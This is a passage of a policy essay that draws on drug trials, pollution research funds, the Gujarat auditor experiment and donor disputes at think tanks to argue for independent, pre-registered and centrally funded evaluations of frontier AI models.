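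Turner and colleagues compared the reporting of 74 trials of the older antidepressants, approved between 1987 and 2002, with that of 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. They counted a trial as transparently reported if it appeared in a journal and the article agreed with the FDA about whether the drug had worked. The share of negative trials that met this test rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs met it. Journal articles exaggerated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 standard deviations and the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 (0.29 in the journals against 0.24 in the FDA's files).

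This is a large improvement, but registration may not be the only cause. The results law arrived soon after the journals' rule, attitudes to transparency were changing, and the newer trials were about three times as large. Of the study's 15 negative trials of newer drugs, six of the eight with a registry number met the test, compared with one of the seven without. But five of those seven were vilazodone trials, so one company's behaviour could account for most of the difference. The two registered trials that failed the test, both of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, appeared in a journal with significant results where the FDA had found none. Registration makes this sort of switch easier to detect, but only if someone checks.

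Other evidence points the same way. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, which covers many areas of medicine, found that unregistered trials tended to show larger effects, although the difference was not statistically significant.

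### What an AI evaluation would have to fix in advance

A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, but an AI company that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually benefits when the test finds nothing. It can make that result more likely by using few attempts or poor tools to draw out the dangerous behavior, much as a drug company can make its drug look better by giving the rival drug at too low a dose. A registered plan would therefore have to fix the exact version of the model, the tools and prompts, the number of attempts and the computing budget. If the company also wants to claim that its model is safer than a competitor's, the plan should commit it to testing both equally hard.

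The plan would also need to name the tasks, the main score and the result that would count as dangerous. If the company sets the threshold after seeing the scores, it can always choose one just above them. Publishing the tasks could spoil the test, because developers might train models on them. Evaluators could instead leave a sealed copy of the tasks with a third party and publish it once they retire the test. They should be free to report behaviour that nobody planned to look for, as long as they label it as unplanned.

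Deciding which evaluations to register is harder. Developers test models constantly, and registering every internal check would be impractical. But if a company could see the results before deciding what to register, it could leave out the failures, as happened with vilazodone in the journals. A workable rule might cover every evaluation meant to inform a decision to release a model. The company would register each one before testing starts and publish the result, whatever it is, by a fixed date.

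Someone outside the company would also need a complete list of those evaluations. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because the companies had to give the FDA all their trials.

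## Two joint government-industry funds: the Health Effects Institute and the NIH alcohol trial

A government can demand companies' results, but it can also share the cost of research with them. The United States has tried this with research on air pollution and alcohol.

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, has studied pollution since 1980 with money from car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them. Its best-known project confirmed findings that industry had challenged. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsored, collapsed in June 2018, four months after it began. Alcohol companies had pledged money through a separate foundation, but had already discussed the trial's design with the scientists who hoped to run it.

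### How the institute's firewall works

In the late 1970s the head of the EPA and the chief executives of car companies wanted research on vehicle emissions that both sides could trust. The Health Effects Institute described the resulting firewall in slides for the National Academies.

The Health Effects Institute's first safeguard is the way it is funded. The EPA typically pays half of the core budget and industry pays the other half, which in 2000 came from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. The two sides tend to want different answers, since the EPA has to defend its pollution limits and the car makers have to pay to meet them. Core contributions also fund the institute's whole programme, so a company can't reserve its share for a study it likes.

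The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the board of directors, but after that they have no say over appointments. The board appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

The Research Committee then chooses all the studies by competition. At HEI Energy, a newer programme on oil and gas with the same structure, this committee also writes the calls for proposals and oversees the work. A committee that has picked and supervised a study has some stake in its success, so a separate Review Committee judges the results. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with the Review Committee's commentary. This prevents sponsors from suppressing studies they dislike, as drug companies did with failed antidepressant trials.

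The board is probably the weakest point, because the sponsors could agree on people who will avoid awkward questions. Their opposed interests limit this risk, since a director has to be acceptable to both the car makers and their regulator, the EPA. But this offers no protection if an EPA administrator shares the industry's views.

### Checking the studies behind the 1997 limits

The firewall faced a hard test in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across), based partly on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults from 1982 to 1989 and found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted of 50 cities.

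Some critics suspected that the studies had not fully accounted for smoking or sedentary habits. Others objected that a few years of pollution measurements could not reveal the effects of long-term exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted outsiders to have the original data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society therefore asked the institute to organize an independent reanalysis and offered it full access to their data.

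The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the Institute kept the work independent. The board appointed a nine-member expert panel. It excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study, but did not automatically exclude scientists who had publicly given opinions on the new limits. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this line of research.

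Thirteen teams applied for the reanalysis. The panel checked the best candidates for conflicts of interest, looking for research designed to support a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's own scientific review. These checks covered ties to the regulator as well as to its opponents. The panel chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

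Industry had a chance to comment on the design. An advisory board that included people from Mobil, the United Auto Workers union and the EPA commented on the analysis plan, and the institute presented the plan for public comment in April 1998. Krewski's team and the expert panel then decided what to do.

The team first audited a sample of the data and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors in the coding and inclusion of subjects, but correcting them did not materially change the results. It estimated a relative risk of death of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 originally, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17. The two studies' figures cover different ranges of pollution. If risk rises by a constant percentage with each microgram of fine particles per cubic metre, they correspond to about 14% more deaths per 10 micrograms in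 the first study and 7% in the second.

The team then tested whether other factors could explain the association. Adding variables that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and allowing smoking and body weight to change over time barely affected the results. But accounting for the general decline in pollution in the six cities substantially weakened the association there, although it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, adding sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, weakened the association with fine particles. So did accounting for neighbouring cities' tendency to have similar pollution and mortality.

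Industry critics could no longer plausibly blame faulty data or obvious omissions, but the EPA had to consider that other pollutants might share responsibility with fine particles. The reviewers also cautioned that no single study of this kind can establish cause. A funder with control over the text would have had good reason to remove one of these findings.

### Slow work and less public money

The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication. That was acceptable for pollution limits, which the EPA was due to review in time for decisions in 2002, but an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. The institute was slow in its early days too. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that the institute had completed four of 49 research projects.

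That audit is now forty years old, and the institute's own account of its firewall can't establish how well the rules work day to day. The firewall also does little to ensure that the institute studies topics both sponsors would rather avoid. The Research Committee is free to propose such work, but it depends on funding that either sponsor could withdraw.

Lately the government's contribution to the original programme has shrunk. According to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. The accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) give these figures for years ending in June:

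| Source of money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |

The EPA still provided more than half of the institute's total revenue in 2025, but most of the EPA's money was for energy research. If all the industry contributions went to the air pollution programme, industry's share of the combined EPA and industry funding for that programme rose from 55% to 70% in a year. The institute also spent about $2.5 million more than it took in, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million.

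The accounts don't include a reason for the fall in air pollution grants. The research plan in EPA records covered 2020 to 2025, so the grants may have fallen partly because a funding period ended. The agency has also been breaking up its Office of Research and Development, according to E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*. Whatever the cause, the institute can lose the equal shares of government and industry funding that protect it from industry, even if no company does anything.

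### Selling a trial to alcohol companies

The alcohol trial was meant to test whether light drinking protects the heart. Older studies had found that people who drank a little had healthier hearts than people who drank nothing, but some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol, and studies that corrected for this found less benefit or none. A randomized trial could avoid this problem. The NIH planned to assign more than 7,000 people to have either one drink a day or none for years, and to track their health over that time.

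The trial would cost $100 million. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018) reports that five companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) pledged at least $68 million of this to the Foundation for the NIH. The foundation would pass the money to the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the NIH institute in charge of the trial. Scientists would compete for the grant, and NIH policy prohibited staff from soliciting such donations. Formally, then, the companies would neither negotiate with the staff nor choose the researchers.

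The negotiations began years before the competition. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge) analysed emails from June 2013 to February 2015 that the NIH later released. Two researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. Trade associations and other companies soon joined the discussions. The International Center for Alcohol Policies, which alcohol producers sponsored, collected their questions and arranged calls.

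Staff at the alcohol institute knew that they were close to breaking the rules. One warned a colleague that presenting anything directly to industry could count as soliciting a gift. *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking* (Rabin) reports that in another email, from June 2013, a staff member advised against telling a senior official about the possible source of money. That month staff also wrote a business plan noting that companies could use the published data to support whatever claims they chose. *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"* (Dyer, 2018) reports that government scientists told executives the trial could provide the evidence needed "if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet".

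The companies asked about most of the design, including whom to enrol, how many people to include and whether to count breast cancer as an outcome. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Carlsberg proposed trial centres in Russia, China and Denmark, and Copenhagen became one of the sites. A representative of Suntory, another drinks company, asked whether the researchers would publish negative or mixed results. Kenneth Mukamal, the Harvard scientist who became the trial's leader, said they would, but added that the trial would not enrol people at high risk of breast cancer.

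In 2017 Mukamal told the New York Times that he had "literally no contact" with the alcohol industry in planning the trial. The title page of the trial's protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2018), listed only the government's alcohol institute as the funder.

### A trial that could miss the harm

Reviewers for the NIH criticized the trial's design mainly because it was too small and too short to assess cancer properly, and because its main measure of heart disease left out heart failure, which alcohol can cause. The trial could therefore have shown a benefit while missing the harms.

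A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how the trial could miss an increase in breast cancer. Suppose that 4,000 women join, half of them drink, and the researchers follow everyone for six years. Suppose also that 3 in 1,000 non-drinkers get breast cancer each year and that a daily drink raises the risk by 10%. The expected number of cases is then 2,000 × 6 × 0.003 = 36 among the non-drinkers and about 40 among the drinkers. But the standard error of the difference is roughly √(36 + 40), or about 9 cases, so chance would easily hide a difference of 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would need more than forty times as many women.

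The researchers have a partial defense. A trial can be useful even if it answers only one question. No affordable trial could have measured a small increase in breast cancer, and excluding people at high risk of it is a reasonable precaution. The researchers also told grant reviewers in 2016 that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects".

However, the trial can't show that drinking is safe if it can't detect the main harms, and the companies heard that it would show drinking is safe. In February 2015 Mukamal and institute staff edited an email to an industry group so that it promised a finding "that moderate drinking is safe". They added that the trial would answer the World Health Organization's position that no level of alcohol is safe.

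Before the NIH had finished its inquiry, Borkowski (2018) was concerned that the researchers' need for sponsors had shaped the trial's design. This worried her more than the possibility that they would alter data or hide results. Her example was that earlier trials had supplied participants with a particular type of alcohol, while this one let them choose among several, which suited sponsors that sold different drinks. Letting participants choose also had a scientific justification, because it was closer to how people ordinarily drink.

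This ambiguity makes it hard to judge how much the companies changed. The emails contain many requests but few clear cases in which one altered the protocol. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless argue that officials, researchers and companies produced the biased design together. Officials admitted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so the researchers had to offer a design that executives would pay for. That need could have given the companies a large influence even if they didn't edit the protocol.

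### The NIH's inquiry

The New York Times revealed the campaign for industry money in March 2018. Within days the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced an inquiry, according to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history of the controversy. Anheuser-Busch InBev stopped funding the trial on June 9 (Healio, 2018). On June 15 Collins's advisers voted unanimously to end the trial (Scientific American), and the NIH agreed. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of the private donations.

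The inquiry concluded that staff had improperly sought money from alcohol companies and steered the grant to a scientist of their choosing. A separate NIH office also found that a few employees had broken the gift policy and bypassed the rules for fair competition. The inquiry's most serious criticism was that staff and industry representatives appeared to have deliberately framed the science to favour a finding of benefit. Mukamal and his colleagues said they stood "fully and forcefully" behind the trial's integrity.

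Carome, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the NIH had investigated itself. Collins chose the members of the inquiry and put his own deputy in charge. That is a good reason to doubt that the inquiry thoroughly examined what the director's office knew. It is less reason to doubt the findings against the alcohol institute's staff, since the NIH had little to gain from exaggerating its own employees' misconduct.

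Collins doubted that anyone would believe the trial's results even if it continued, according to NPR's *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018). The cancellation left the trial's question open. The National Academies later reviewed the evidence on moderate drinking but reached no conclusions with high certainty, and they considered such certainty unlikely without a randomized trial (National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*).

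### What the intermediary has to separate

Both arrangements had a formal intermediary. The Foundation for the NIH handled the companies' payments but did not separate the companies from the people designing the trial. The companies heard about one study and then decided whether to fund it, so the scientists had a strong incentive to make it attractive to them. The Health Effects Institute's core sponsors pay for a programme before its committee has chosen the studies. A car maker that dislikes a study can leave the institute, but it can't make its contribution conditional on changing the design.

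Both funds had contact with industry, but they differed in how open that contact was and how much leverage it gave companies. Mobil's representative saw the plan for the pollution reanalysis and could criticize it, but so could a trade union and the public, and the experts were free to ignore them all. The alcohol executives commented in private and could withdraw about two-thirds of the budget if they disliked the answers.

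The public partners' interests also differed. The EPA had relied on the pollution studies that industry attacked, whereas the alcohol institute wanted its trial to happen and needed the companies to pay for it. Government money does little to offset a company's influence when officials want the same result as the company, or want its money. An AI company that joins a pooled fund, such as the UK government's fund for AI alignment research, should therefore commit its money before anyone chooses the projects, and officials who raise money from companies should not help choose them.

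## An experiment on who pays the auditor

Nobody can rerun the alcohol trial with different sponsors to see what would have changed. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, while other factories kept the old arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors filed far fewer false reports under the new arrangement, and that pollution fell.

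Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Each year, highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court tried to limit the conflict of interest in plants hiring their own auditors. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

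Prices suggest these rules weren't working. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought in work. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

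### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked, but not at which plants.

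In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

### False reports and real pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that is legal but not suspiciously low. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, so the plants had not just cleaned up enough to comply.

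The pattern held across all the pollutants. These percentages combine the estimates from the study's main regression:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The gap, which measures false reports of compliance, shrank by 81%, from 28.8 to 5.4 points. Comparing the auditors' reports alone would have understated the change in honesty, because plants under the new system also appeared somewhat cleaner. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

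About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the other group contributed to this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the worst plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

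The board's penalties probably explain why only the worst plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, even with an honest auditor.

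### What the trial can and can't separate

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and its sample was too small to test them one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Nor did it test Duflo and colleagues' plausible argument that the parts depended on each other. They argue that without repeat measurements, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, plants could still reward leniency with repeat business.

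Accuracy pay began a year later, which allows a weaker test of its effect. Just as it started, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Two other changes could have contributed to the jump. The number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27 that year, and the researchers had shown auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings.

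The researchers raised the money for the study's central pool, and the plants did not pay into it. The trial therefore can't show whether auditors would have been as honest if the plants had jointly funded the pool.

The trial is still much stronger evidence than a comparison of funded and unfunded studies. Selection effects can distort such a comparison, and nobody has a separate measurement of a drug's true effect to check the published one against. The Gujarat trial chose at random which plants changed systems, and its repeat measurements gave an independent estimate of the true values.

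The researchers could also compare how the same audit firm reported under each system, which Oostrom could not do with drug researchers. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Using data from both years, the researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore can't come only from more honest auditors signing up.

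The comparison has some weaknesses. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year. The rates were similar in both groups, but adjusting for the missing reports reduced the estimated fall in false reports from 23.4 points to 19. The researchers also selected old-system plants for remeasurement partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so those plants were not a purely random sample.

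Gujarat later adopted the main changes. 3ie (2019), an organization that supported the study, reports that the board approved random allocation, predetermined fees and repeat measurements in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The state also began paying all the auditors centrally, according to a grant report reposted by Grantome. India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), also provide for random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). Governments evidently consider the system practical, but the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors.

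### Measuring smoke and judging an AI system

The new system relied on cheap repeat measurements. The colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, and each pollutant had a legal limit. Cheating was risky because each auditor made many visits. If an auditor falsified ten visits and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the colleges would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of repeating at least one. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. But the accuracy score averaged the differences over several pollutants, and random variation tends to cancel out in an average, while consistent under-reporting doesn't.

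Some AI tests could be checked this way, with a second team running the same questions on the same version of a model and comparing the scores. Other conclusions are much harder to check. An evaluator may have to judge whether a model that failed to help build a weapon would have succeeded with better prompts, or whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Honest experts could disagree about that, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either had slanted their findings. Paying evaluators to agree with the checker could make their judgments worse, because they might start guessing what the checker thinks.

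Random assignment also works best with plenty of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and all of them may hope to work for the same developers later. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. AI evaluators, including those working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, would probably need that time too, but longer assignments would also give them more time to grow close to the staff they assess.

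The cleaner water in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. Honest reports on AI models may change little if nobody can act on them.

### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund is the closest AI equivalent of Gujarat's central pool. They cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. The auditor overlooked signs of fraud. Their fund would choose and pay assessors, so a developer could not drop one after a bad report. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

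The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. That could give companies considerable influence while the fund set its rules. At the Health Effects Institute, the EPA's money helped offset the car makers' influence, but the AI fund would rely mainly on companies and partly on philanthropists. An assessor could criticize one developer without losing its own income, but might hesitate to recommend a test that would delay all of them.

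The contribution formula could also be unfair because it would depend on capital spending. A developer that rents its computing may have little capital spending, so it could pay much less than a rival that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous.

Getting companies to take part may be harder still. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they didn't file an audit, yet many didn't, although some disputed that the requirement applied to them. A voluntary fund carries no such threat. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, but they acknowledge that this would require strong liability laws and that the global nature of AI risks makes it difficult. Competitors who pool money may also run into antitrust law, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit in charge.

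Koivula and Tlaie's plan already includes rotation and accreditation, but Gujarat had both under the old system, and its auditors still filed false reports. Letting the fund choose and pay the assessors is more promising. Even then, the plan has no real counterpart to Gujarat's repeat measurements. They mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, but that person could belong to the same organization. They agree that funding alone is not enough and that assessors would also need sufficient access to the models.

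### Who hires the auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must retain its own independent auditor every year and may pay it directly.

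The law does bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. The auditor must also have relevant expertise and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. However, the law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron. The law also doesn't stop a developer from replacing its auditor the following year over unfavorable findings.

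In some ways these protections are weaker than Gujarat's were before the trial. Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could work for one plant. The Illinois law does neither, and it has no random assignment or repeat audits.

Repeat audits might be more practical here than for judgments about whether a model is safe. The Illinois auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, which include following the developer's own published safety framework. A second auditor could recheck much of this from the same documents.

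Outsiders will find it harder to check the auditor's work. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts where it safely can. The copy the state has a right to see is also redacted. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

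One argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that few firms may have the necessary expertise. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them. But they add that, in recent US experience, even a market with very few auditors has not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

Illinois could move towards central payment without building a system from scratch. Large developers must already pay the state a share of the cost of administering the law. That money now covers only administration, but legislators could let the agency that collects it also collect audit fees and assign the auditors.

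## Critics of technology donors at New America and Harvard

Repeat measurements exposed false reports in Gujarat, but they can't reveal criticism that a researcher decided not to publish. Evidence that donors silence critics often comes from public disputes, after someone has lost a job. In 2017 the Washington think tank New America fired Barry Lynn, a critic of monopolies, after his team praised a European Union fine on Google, a major donor. In 2023 Joan Donovan, who studies online misinformation, alleged that Harvard had closed her research project to please donors with ties to Meta.

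### Google's money at New America

Eric Schmidt was a founding board member of New America and later its chairman. In 2017 he was also executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Intercept (2017) puts total donations from Google and Schmidt's family foundation at $21 million. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, puts the figure at nearly $20 million, including gifts from Schmidt himself.

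Companies supplied only 12% of New America's revenue in 2016, but it had no endowment and its finances looked shaky. Going into 2017, it privately forecast that its net assets would fall by $11 million. It beat its fundraising goal that year, but its leaders couldn't have known that when the dispute began.

Lynn ran Open Markets, a New America programme on corporate power. In June 2016 it held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak about the dangers of monopolies. Before the event, Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, emailed Lynn that the organization was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". She was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted talking points on why Google had received no warning. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues about the event, that it was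 public, and that his co-sponsor had tried to get Google employees onto a panel. He also said his team did not normally alert outside companies to its work.

On June 27, 2017, the EU fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. Schmidt reportedly complained to Slaughter, and the statement temporarily disappeared from New America's website. On June 29 Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave, and gave him two months to find it a new home. According to *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017), she accused him in her email of "imperiling the institution as a whole" but denied that the content of his work had anything to do with the decision. She fired him on August 30, the day the New York Times reported the story.

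### Displeasure or a threat

The main factual dispute is whether Schmidt threatened to stop giving. Lynn (2017), in *I Criticized Google. It Got Me Fired. That's Corporate Power*, wrote that Slaughter had told him so. In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), his colleague Sarah Miller described an ultimatum that the funding would end unless Lynn's team left. She too was relaying what she said Slaughter had told Lynn, and neither she nor Lynn claimed to have heard it from Schmidt.

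Google's spokesperson denied that Schmidt had threatened the funding or that the company had any role in removing Open Markets. She would not deny that he was displeased, but said in The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017) that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things". Jonathan Soros, New America's co-chair, told staff that Google and Schmidt had not threatened funding or tried to interfere, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. Google said its funding for 2017 was unchanged and that it would keep supporting New America. That is weak evidence either way, because Open Markets was already leaving by then.

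In a statement from New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the dismissal "absolutely false". She blamed the dismissal on Lynn's repeated refusal to follow the organization's standards of openness and collegiality. Several facts support her account. Open Markets had done this work at New America for more than ten years, and New America kept the programme for a year after the Warren conference. Slaughter had also offered to turn the programme into an independent organization, as New America had done with others.

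But her explanation still involves the donor. She told Lynn that his behaviour had troubled her and his colleagues for over a year, and the only earlier incident in the emails New America released is the Warren conference, which was also about Google. She complained that he gave too little notice when his work affected other programmes, which it could do because a donor might react to it. When staff demanded answers, she told them that if New America knew something really bad about a donor, basic courtesy required giving a "heads-up". She later told Cohen that there had never been a rule about this.

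The emails make it likely that worry about Google's money contributed to the decision, but they don't show that Google asked for anything. Schmidt's messages to Slaughter, and any notes of their calls, could settle whether he made a threat. Testing the collegiality explanation would require knowing how New America treated other programme directors who surprised their colleagues with work that upset no donor. New America released three of Slaughter's emails, without Lynn's replies, so the public can't judge either point.

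### Harvard and the Facebook documents

Donovan joined the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, in December 2018 and led a project on media manipulation. In October 2021 she obtained internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. Later that month she discussed them with the Dean's Council, which raises money for the school. One member, Elliot Schrage, had been Facebook's head of communications until 2018. Donovan says that he dominated the discussion and accused her of misreading the documents. Schrage told The Logic that a similar account in the press was "inaccurate and misleading".

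On December 7, 2021, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for a centre on artificial intelligence. Whistleblower Aid, the legal non-profit that represents Donovan, set out her allegations in *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), which it sent to Harvard and the US Department of Education. The disclosure alleges that in August 2022 the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, froze her hiring and fundraising and told her that she did not have academic freedom. In January 2023 the school barred her from holding public events. That July it told her that her job would end on August 31, sixteen months before her contract was due to expire.

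Some of this rests on documents, including the emails about Donovan's contract and its early end. In another email, Elmendorf wrote that donors should hear "a consistent and accurate explanation" of what was happening to her project. The evidence for the August 2022 conversation is Donovan's own recollection. She also points to Elmendorf's friendship with Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer. He had advised Sandberg when she was an undergraduate, and he attended her wedding in 2022. The friendship gave him a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that he acted on it.

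Harvard called the claims of unfair treatment and donor interference false. According to The Harvard Crimson (2023), Harvard said a faculty member must lead every research project at the school. Donovan was staff, and the school said it had looked for a faculty leader, failed to find one and then allowed more than a year to wind the project down. It also denied firing her and said most of her team had stayed in new roles. Donovan replied that nobody had told her about the rule when she was hired and that Harvard routinely granted exceptions to it.

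Elmendorf's explanation partly fits Donovan's account of their conversation. He told The Harvard Crimson that academic freedom at the school belongs to the faculty and includes the final say over which projects to pursue, what money to seek and when to publish. He may therefore have told Donovan, a staff researcher, that she had no academic freedom. She concluded that he would stop any work that might upset Facebook, but he could have meant only that she was not a professor.

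### How strong is the link to the gift?

The $500 million pledge is the most striking part of Donovan's case but probably not the strongest. None of the money went to the Kennedy School, and the pledge came eight months before the alleged freeze. Negotiations over such a large gift probably also began before Donovan had the documents. Harvard still had a reason to keep the donors happy in the hope of further gifts, but that reason applied to anyone at Harvard who studied Facebook.

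The Facebook archive also survived. Latanya Sweeney, the Kennedy School professor who ran it, said that Meta had not influenced her work and that Donovan's disclosure contained many falsehoods. If Harvard had wanted to protect Facebook, closing the archive would have been more obvious than closing a broader project on media manipulation. One could object that Donovan was the more prominent public critic, and that a university could keep the documents online and still want her to stop talking about them.

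Harvard would also have to explain why Sweeney's role in Donovan's project did not satisfy the rule. Sweeney, a professor, had been the project's co-principal investigator, though she may not have been willing or able to lead it.

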